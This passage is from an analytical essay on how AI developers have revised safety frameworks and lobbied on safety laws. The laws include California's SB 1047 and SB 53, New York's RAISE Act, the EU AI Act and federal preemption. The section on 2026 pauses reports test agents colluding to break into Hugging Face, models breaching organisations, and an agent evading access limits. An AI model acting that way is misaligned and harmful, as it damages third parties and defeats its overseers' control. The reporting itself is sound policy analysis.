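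Support for a rule can be as hard to interpret as opposition. A company may back a rule because it wants to take precautions but would fall behind if it took them alone, or because the rule would burden its competitors. Support is better evidence of concern for safety when the rule would burden the company more than its rivals, or when the company keeps supporting the rule after losing an exemption.

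Public statements are especially weak evidence because companies can easily make them whatever their motives. Fairfield and Charman imagine a presidential adviser who says that Congress passed a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. If the president's staff had instead bribed members of Congress, the adviser would have good reason to tell the same story. Similarly, suppose 95% of trapped companies would say that they support sensible federal regulation, and so would 80% of underminers. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, which would raise the probability of the trap from 50% to only 54%.

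Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. Suppose 30% of trapped companies, but only 3% of underminers, would publicly back a specific bill and leave a trade group that opposed it. Seeing a company do both would then be 10 times as likely if it were trapped, which would raise the probability that it is trapped from 50% to 91%.

Evidence can also look stronger than it is when several items come from the same source. Suppose the company's trade group in the worked example sends legislators a copy of the company's letter against the rule. Counting the two letters as independent evidence would raise the probability of undermining from 40% to 53%, although we would have learned almost nothing new. Fairfield and Charman advise asking how surprising each new item would be to someone who already knew about the earlier ones. By that standard, twenty news stories about one leaked memo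 add little to the memo.

Finally, the calculation treats the four motives as mutually exclusive, but executives may have several at once. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating each mixture as a separate explanation. They list five explanations for why presidents broke their campaign promises on trade, ranging from a desire to serve voters, through various mixtures, to a desire for corrupt gain. With four motives, the list would become unmanageable. It is simpler to ask, for each company and each measure, which motive mattered most to the people who directed the resistance. A company might be trapped when it shortens its safety tests and sincerely opposed to a bill the following month, so proof of its motive in one case is only weak evidence about its motive in the other.

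## Why have AI developers weakened some safety commitments and kept others?

Since 2023 several frontier developers have published frameworks describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Because the companies wrote these commitments themselves, they can't blame legislators for bad drafting, as they can when they fight a law. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since revised their frameworks to take less careful rivals into account. But in 2026 both companies also halted some of their own work for safety reasons and presented the halts as their own decisions.

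### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The pledge remained through *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which set out the safeguards a model needed if it had dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the pledge.

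| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Recommendations for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| When Anthropic must stop | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | If it leads, it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
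| If a rival is careless | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No promise to delay, unless Anthropic has a significant lead |

The ASL-3 Security Standard is a set of defences meant to stop most attackers, though not the most determined governments, from stealing a model.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a good case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In that second case, Anthropic must match their precautions.

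A footnote in version 2.2 already made an exception for careless rivals, so the main change is to what happens by default, when Anthropic can't tell how careful its nearest rival is. The old policy required Anthropic to pause in that case if its own safeguards weren't ready, but under the new one it has made no promise, because it lacks evidence that either situation applies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell.

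Anthropic's stated reason for giving up the pledge closely resembles the competitive trap. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of the trap.

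The pledge was also about to become harder to keep. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote on its policy updates page that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Under Version 2.2, that ability required security that Anthropic already had and a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, required at least enough security to stop governments from stealing the model. Anthropic had set that requirement in March 2025, when its models were less capable and it was less likely to have to meet the requirement soon.

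This timing fits both a company trapped by competition and an indifferent one, since either would drop a promise as it became harder to keep. The positions Anthropic has kept fit a trapped company better. It still recommends similar protections for the whole industry and writes that outside bodies should ideally decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. An indifferent company would have little reason to write this, although doing so is easy. The recommendations also make it unlikely that Anthropic dropped its promises because it sincerely thinks the safeguards are useless.

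Anthropic claims that pausing while its rivals continue could make the world less safe, and may sincerely believe it. The claim holds in Polborn's model, where a player that keeps tighter restrictions than its rivals protects nobody, but fails in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a credible commitment to go slower leads rivals to slow down too. The claim also assumes that Anthropic is safer than whoever would take its place, which is easy for people at Anthropic to believe.

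Critics have mostly objected to the loss of trust. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it has broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, is less hostile. It treats an honest policy as better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. That would matter beyond the companies because, as GovAI notes, such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

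### What Anthropic kept, and what it changed quietly

Anthropic kept or added measures that don't require it to stop. It promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, to keep its existing protections against misuse for biological weapons, and not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies create, its board and an outside trust must explicitly approve the risk report. A competitive trap would lead a company to keep promises like these and give up the ones that could make it fall behind its competitors.

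Later versions have changed the policy less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and appears to still be in force in December, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This commits it to very little, since a company is always free to pause. A more substantial revision gave the outside trust the power to demand external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 also narrowed access to unredacted risk reports. Anthropic must now show them to at least 200 employees, whereas under Version 3.0 it promised them to all staff with regular clearance. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

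Competition explains some changes less well than it explains the lost pledge. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define its tests for the next level of danger before it developed models at the current level, saying the promise added unnecessary complexity. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the change when the company released Claude 4 Opus, a model that would have triggered the requirement. Writing those tests would have taken staff time but need not have slowed a release by much, so competitive pressure is a weak excuse for dropping the promise.

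How Anthropic announced this change is also some evidence of how candid it was. On its update page, Anthropic said that the March 2025 version added a general commitment to reconsider its thresholds, but didn't mention the promise that this replaced. It mentioned both in the changelog inside the policy. A company that wanted to hide the change wouldn't have recorded it in a public document, but most readers would have missed it.

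### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made its own allowance for careless rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic gave up its pledge. It revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards they need. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

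The third condition is weaker than it sounds, because once a careless rival has released a dangerous system, one more such system may add little to the total risk. Anthropic's old footnote relied on the same reasoning, that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Suppose the first careless release creates a 10% risk of catastrophe and each later one adds one percentage point. Four more companies could each truthfully say that their own contribution was small, but together they would raise the risk to 14%.

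In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both had policies that let them lower their safeguards if a rival did. Such rules could let one company's lapse spread through the industry. The condition that OpenAI publicly acknowledge the change is more useful, because outsiders can check whether it did. If OpenAI loosened its requirements without saying so, it would be breaking its own rule and couldn't blame competition for its silence.

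Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause about rivals and of a separate change that turned mandatory testing for the ability to spread disinformation into a voluntary consideration. The Decoder notes that the new framework appeared soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay by an outside critic, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. If that is right, OpenAI may have little need for the clause, since it can already decide for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient.

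The case of the disinformation tests suggests that law can make companies do safety work when competition can't. OpenAI later published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and which lists harmful manipulation among the risks. A company that thought such work harmful would have complained about having to resume it, whereas one that had dropped it to save effort would simply comply once the law changed. OpenAI's conduct looks more like that of a company saving effort, though a document written for regulators doesn't show how thoroughly the company tests.

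OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will keep revising the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that a larger revision was coming, so the clause about rivals may not last.

### The pauses of 2026

An attack by OpenAI's own software prompted that revision. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported. According to Tahiti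 Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, Google and Meta have also reported models doing things in testing that their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden.

OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work. The table's sources are Axios and the companies' posts for August; the Press Trust of India, the Associated Press and Reuters for September; and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* for November.

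| Step | What came first | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training aimed at deployment (August) | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, with its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests (August) | The three breaches | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent got around limits on its internet access | Until OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |
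| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | No new date announced at the time |
| Anthropic delays training its next model and pauses general release of new frontier models (November) | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks for training |

News reports linked the September pause to different incidents. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that got around the limits, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites during the summer.

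Before the July incidents, the harm from a badly controlled agent was mostly hypothetical, and most of it would have fallen on people outside the company. Afterwards, a company whose agents broke into someone else's computers could expect investigations, lawsuits and worried customers. The company involved changed its conduct within weeks. This fits a company trapped by competition, which can slow down more safely when its main rival is slowing down too. It also fits an indifferent company, which becomes careful once carelessness threatens its own interests. It is harder to reconcile with a company that wants to defeat safety measures whatever the consequences for itself.

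But the steps taken in August and September are weak evidence that either company cares about people outside it, because an agent that ignores its instructions is also a bad product. Tsoy's model predicts that companies will pay for safety that their customers notice, and a business that gives an AI agent access to its computer systems will notice if the agent attacks someone. The incidents were also hard to hide. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

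Anthropic's delay in November is more informative because Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had prompted it. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company moved the start of training from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It has moved dozens of employees to that work and plans to move more than 100 others, Tahiti Infos reports. Amodei said the setbacks led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News, but he gave no figure. He published his explanation 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors could immediately punish a delay by selling their shares.

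Anthropic chose this delay on its own, after saying in February that it couldn't commit to following its recommendations alone. The two positions are consistent, because a company can refuse to bind itself and still choose caution later, but the delay suggests that Anthropic has more room for caution than its February statement implied. By Gan's formula, a lab that finishes six weeks after two equal rivals still has about a 31% chance of winning, compared with 33% for a lab that keeps pace. A pause of unknown length, which the old pledge could have required, would be riskier for the company.

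Anthropic has also kept competing. Scripps News notes that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced ones. A delay that a company didn't promise in advance gives rivals less reason to slow down than a binding commitment would, because they can't count on the company to delay again.

### Promises to slow down together

Amodei had asked the industry to slow down before he delayed his own company's work. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk's post, "Dario is right", did not commit his company,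 xAI, to any of the steps.

The leaders thus agreed in principle about speed but made promises only about inspection. A company trapped by competition would do this, because evaluators wouldn't hold it back the way a slower pace would. A company that wanted credit for concern without giving up much would do the same. Evaluators could still be useful, because if they can confirm that a rival has slowed down, they remove one of the main obstacles to an agreement, which is that nobody can tell who is keeping it.

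Elon Musk had endorsed restraint in a post, but Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. A company's public position on a slowdown does not reliably predict what it will do with its next model.

In November Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. The rule is meant to slow a process in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can check them. If Anthropic trained such a model every four months, its researchers would be without the newest one about 12% of the time and could use the previous one meanwhile. The rule will therefore slow research only slightly, though it gives staff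 two weeks to find problems before they rely on the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also intends to publish policy proposals on the pace of development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives individual decisions a large role. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". If so, competition can't fully explain why developers fail to hold a model back in such cases. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

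In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. His more damaging point is about Amodei's strategy of setting an example that pushes other companies to improve. Zvi writes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can do this from second place. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind without losing its influence, which weakens its February argument for giving up the pledge.

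### Does safety work follow commercial value?

If incentives drive what companies do, companies should put most of their safety research into problems whose solutions also improve their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) offers a partial test of this. It sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about better ways to train models on human feedback. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots easier to sell because they become more helpful and less likely to offend.

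The researchers found no papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and none on controlling models that may be working against their developers. They predicted that companies would have little more reason to study interacting systems. Two years after the period the study covered, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack. The company may have studied the problem in the meantime, but this sequence of events is what we would expect if companies neglect a danger until it harms them.

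Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model, fits less well. It was the second-largest group, with 24% of the papers, although few customers pay for it directly. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies might also want a good reputation or expect regulators to demand explanations of AI decisions. But with three possible incentives, almost any topic could be explained as profitable. The researchers also counted only published papers and did not analyze the values of companies' leaders, so their results can't show how much those values matter.

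Anthropic has since met one of its safety targets early. It had planned to build, by January 2027, a system at least as good as outside hackers at finding ways around its defences against chemical and biological weapons misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished in October 2026. This work mainly protects people who aren't Anthropic's customers, so it counts against the idea that companies invest only in safety they can sell. However, it didn't require Anthropic to slow down, and the company judged its own success.

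Experts consider competition a serious danger in its own right. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, and the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would lead to a catastrophe within five years. If companies and governments took practical precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10%, but competitive dynamics was not one of them. These are estimates of danger, so they can't show why a particular company changed a particular promise.

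Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic gives more direct evidence about that. The two have similar products, investors and rivals, and by early 2026 each had made some of its safeguards depend on what its competitors did. After the incidents, both paused training within weeks. Their leaders often disagree, so these similarities suggest that structural pressure explains a good deal of how the companies treat their own commitments. They differ mainly in choices that take little time, such as how prominently to announce a change or whether to keep a particular test, and competition does the least to excuse those choices.

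## How have AI companies responded to proposed safety laws?

A company that can't keep its safety promises unless its rivals do the same should welcome a law that binds them all. Companies have had several chances to support such a law since 2022. Many of the proposals also included disclosure requirements that would cost little to meet, and a company in this position should accept those too.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main provisions | What happened |
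|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Safety protocols, yearly outside audits, a shutdown capability, lawsuits by the state | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Large frontier developers | Published safety protocols, incident reports | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after securing changes |
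| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | In force |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, US, 2025 | State governments | A ban on state AI regulation for ten years, later five | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| FRONTIER Act, US, 2026 | Developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model | Risk plans, incident reports, outside audits, limits on state laws | Its Democratic author is rewriting it |

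### California's SB 1047

California Senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that companies would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes but could have designed most details of their safety protocols themselves. The state could have sought fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model with $100 million in computing costs.

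The Nation (2024) reported in August that no major AI company supported California's SB 1047. Google and Meta opposed it unusually strongly, while others let trade associations speak for them or asked for a weaker version. According to ThePrint, Meta wrote that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

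OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, and that states could deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but it proposed no amendments and didn't claim that safety protocols would be expensive or useless. It cited voluntary commitments and an executive order by President Biden as evidence that the federal government was already acting. President Trump revoked the order five months later.

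Anthropic (2024) made a better forecast in its letter to Newsom, writing that safety rules might in theory be best handled federally, but that it doubted Congress would act in time. More than two years later, Congress still hadn't passed such a law. Anthropic also judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that the company could feasibly comply. Amodei's remark in the letter about not legislating too prescriptively sounds less like a delaying tactic in context, because he went on to argue that the immaturity of safety science was also a reason to make companies invest in it.

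Legislators had already adopted many of the amendments Anthropic wanted. The most important one stopped the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices until serious harm had happened or was imminent. Brookings says this significantly reduced the bill's power to protect people. Anthropic also complained that companies would have too little time to report incidents and that employees could abuse the whistleblower protections. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections would have cost little and could have exposed danger, so even the most supportive large developer resisted some of the measures that a company constrained only by competition should accept.

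OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides on California's SB 1047 despite facing similar competitive pressure. The bill would also have applied to Elon Musk's company xAI, yet Musk said California should probably pass it. Competition alone therefore can't explain OpenAI's opposition.

Much of the opposition to SB 1047 came from outside the industry. The critics included the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and the AI researcher Andrew Ng (Fortune, 2024), although Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that the bill still had substantial problems after the amendments. Newsom objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The industry had made nearly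 the opposite complaint, that the bill would burden too many small companies.

### Were the claims against SB 1047 true?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hardest against the bill. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and claimed that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for certain dangerous purposes. This claim was false, because the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which under its text "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

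Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter saying that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. This was false. The bill would have required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about what a model could do would not have been a crime.

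Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the argument more carefully when it wrote to Wiener. It conceded that he was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", but said that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk and might be afraid to build models at all. The concern is reasonable, and some observers outside the industry worried that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the provision. Legislators replaced the perjury penalty with civil liability.

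The firm also told Wiener that the bill would apply to fine-tuned models (existing models given further training) "regardless of training costs". The text at the time did not set a minimum cost for fine-tuning, but it covered only fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, nearly a third of the threshold for new models. If 10^26 calculations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, which few small companies could afford. Legislators later added a minimum cost of $10 million, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

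Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would soon cover start-ups because at least three existing models already exceeded this limit: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. None of these companies was a small start-up, and the firm had compared the total computing power used to train the models with a limit that applied only to fine-tuning.

Li's claim about open-source AI is harder to judge. Li wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate developers who release models for anyone to download, because they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener said the bill had never required them to. Brookings found the text ambiguous, because a June amendment limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but only in one of the two places where it was needed. The final amendments removed the ambiguity.

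Some of these falsehoods probably affected the bill. Brookings thinks the claim about proving safety helped persuade legislators to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which is probably less strict but is better established in law.

Showing that a claim was false doesn't show that the speaker knew it was false. A start-up founder who signed Y Combinator's letter may never have read the bill. Andreessen Horowitz is more likely to have undermined the bill deliberately, because its lawyers had studied the text closely. Lovely also reports that the firm had earlier told President Biden that researchers had resolved the "black box" problem of not knowing how AI models work. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted the claim but left it pinned to the top of his social media page for months. This looks like carelessness about the truth at best, but it doesn't show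 what people at the firm privately believed about SB 1047.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out most of what companies had said they disliked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the final law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. They must also generally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A draft analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also included outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them.

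The new bill was a nearly ideal test of how companies respond to disclosure rules that are easy to meet. It covered all the leading American developers, several of which already published frameworks, and it had no shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote in September 2025. OpenAI had lobbied against it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom that August. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed either the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a relevant US agency. OpenAI had already committed to both, so under this proposal the state would have required almost nothing more from it.

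Lehane made a fair point about duplication when he wrote that the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. OpenAI (2025) also warned that conflicting state rules could slow innovation "without improving safety". But an agreement to let federal experts test models for national security risks doesn't give the public a safety framework to read, so accepting such an agreement as a substitute would have removed duties as well as paperwork. And if the European requirements really were similar, complying with California's would have cost OpenAI little extra, which makes its resistance hard to explain by cost or competition. The resistance fits a sincere belief that states shouldn't regulate frontier AI, or a wish to keep control over what the company disclosed.

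New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Hochul obtained changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

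Companies' objections to the RAISE Act again included the burden on small firms. TechCrunch reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic, which took no official position at the time, worried that the bill's fines could threaten smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the bill, answered that he had written it so that it wouldn't apply to them. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz called the bill stupid and said it would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. OpenAI now lists the act among the laws it has supported.

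### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's law comes closest to binding every rival, because it applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, including Chinese companies and developers of the most capable open models. Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI tried to narrow the EU's AI Act, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for regulation in the United States. In September 2022 the company told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not by itself a high-risk system, according to documents that Time magazine published in June 2023. In May 2023, Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

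OpenAI could sincerely have held both positions, wanting strict rules for dangerous future systems and light rules for the product it was already selling. It asked for licences for models much more capable than GPT-3, and GPT-3 was in fact too weak to cause a catastrophe. Light rules for current products also suited OpenAI's business, so its lobbying for them is little evidence of whether it believed in strict rules for future systems.

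In 2025 companies had to decide whether to sign the code of practice, a voluntary way of showing that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. The code also covers copyright and transparency, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal is therefore hard to interpret, since a company could reject the code without objecting to its safety rules. Signing didn't require companies to give up much, because the Act binds them whether or not they sign, and the code makes it easier for them to prove that they comply.

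### The fight over state laws

In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to pass a federal law that would override, or "preempt", state AI laws without replacing them. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes a ten-year moratorium, later cut to five, that would have taken federal broadband money from states that didn't comply. It names Andreessen Horowitz and Meta as the most aggressive actors and says that much of the technology industry came to support the moratorium. Nguyen's *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* reports that OpenAI had also asked the White House for freedom from state laws early that year.

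A company that held back on safety only because of competition would have had little reason to support the moratorium, which would have left every rival free to be careless, whereas a federal safety standard would have bound them all. Amodei made this case in the New York Times in June 2025, opposing the moratorium and asking for a national transparency standard instead. Companies that backed a moratorium with no replacement must have had another motive, though it could have been indifference or a sincere belief that state laws do more harm than good.

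After the Senate's vote of 99 to 1, supporters also failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

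The White House also opposed a bill from its own party. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes Utah's HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. A state House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026, a White House office told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill didn't survive the session, and Fiefia has said that he withdrew it and plans to bring it back.

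The Utah case shows that government opposition can defeat a disclosure bill that would cost companies little, so we can't count every failed bill as a victory for company lobbyists. Companies may have influenced the administration's views, but the letter isn't evidence that they did.

By 2026, Congress was considering preempting state AI laws while imposing substantive duties on developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that independent auditors would have checked these companies every six months, with full access to their records and systems. Fines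 could reach $1 million a day, so a company just above the revenue threshold that broke one rule for a year could owe $365 million, almost three-quarters of its revenue.

In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how companies develop AI models. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). OpenAI called it a productive step. In September, Representative Sam Liccardo of California said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This support is better evidence for the competitive trap than anything companies did in 2024, because the audits would have been intrusive and bound all the main American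 developers. But the same draft limited state laws, and companies may have valued those limits more than the audits.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan outlined a version with floor preemption, which would leave in force state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

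Companies had asked for national rules and for protection from stricter state laws. Floor preemption would provide only the first, because it would create national duties for every frontier developer but let states add to them. A company that mainly wanted its rivals bound should still support the bill, while one that mainly wanted to escape state laws would lose interest. However, a company that sincerely wanted a single set of rules might also object.

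According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators want to go further by legally requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and by letting the government block unsafe releases. Their draft would also override state laws. A power to block releases would test companies much more severely than a disclosure rule, because it could cost them months of sales.

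### How good are the opponents' reasons?

The best argument for a single national standard is that state laws can contradict each other. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gives the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages and others that restrict the personal information needed to do it. He adds that inconsistent rules are particularly expensive for small companies, which may stop offering services in some states.

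His example concerns online safety for ordinary users, though, and state laws on frontier AI conflict much less. OpenAI itself describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as aligned. Laws can also differ without conflicting. If one state gives a company 15 days to report an incident and another gives it three, the company can satisfy both by reporting within three. Compliance could still become expensive if more states each require their own audits.

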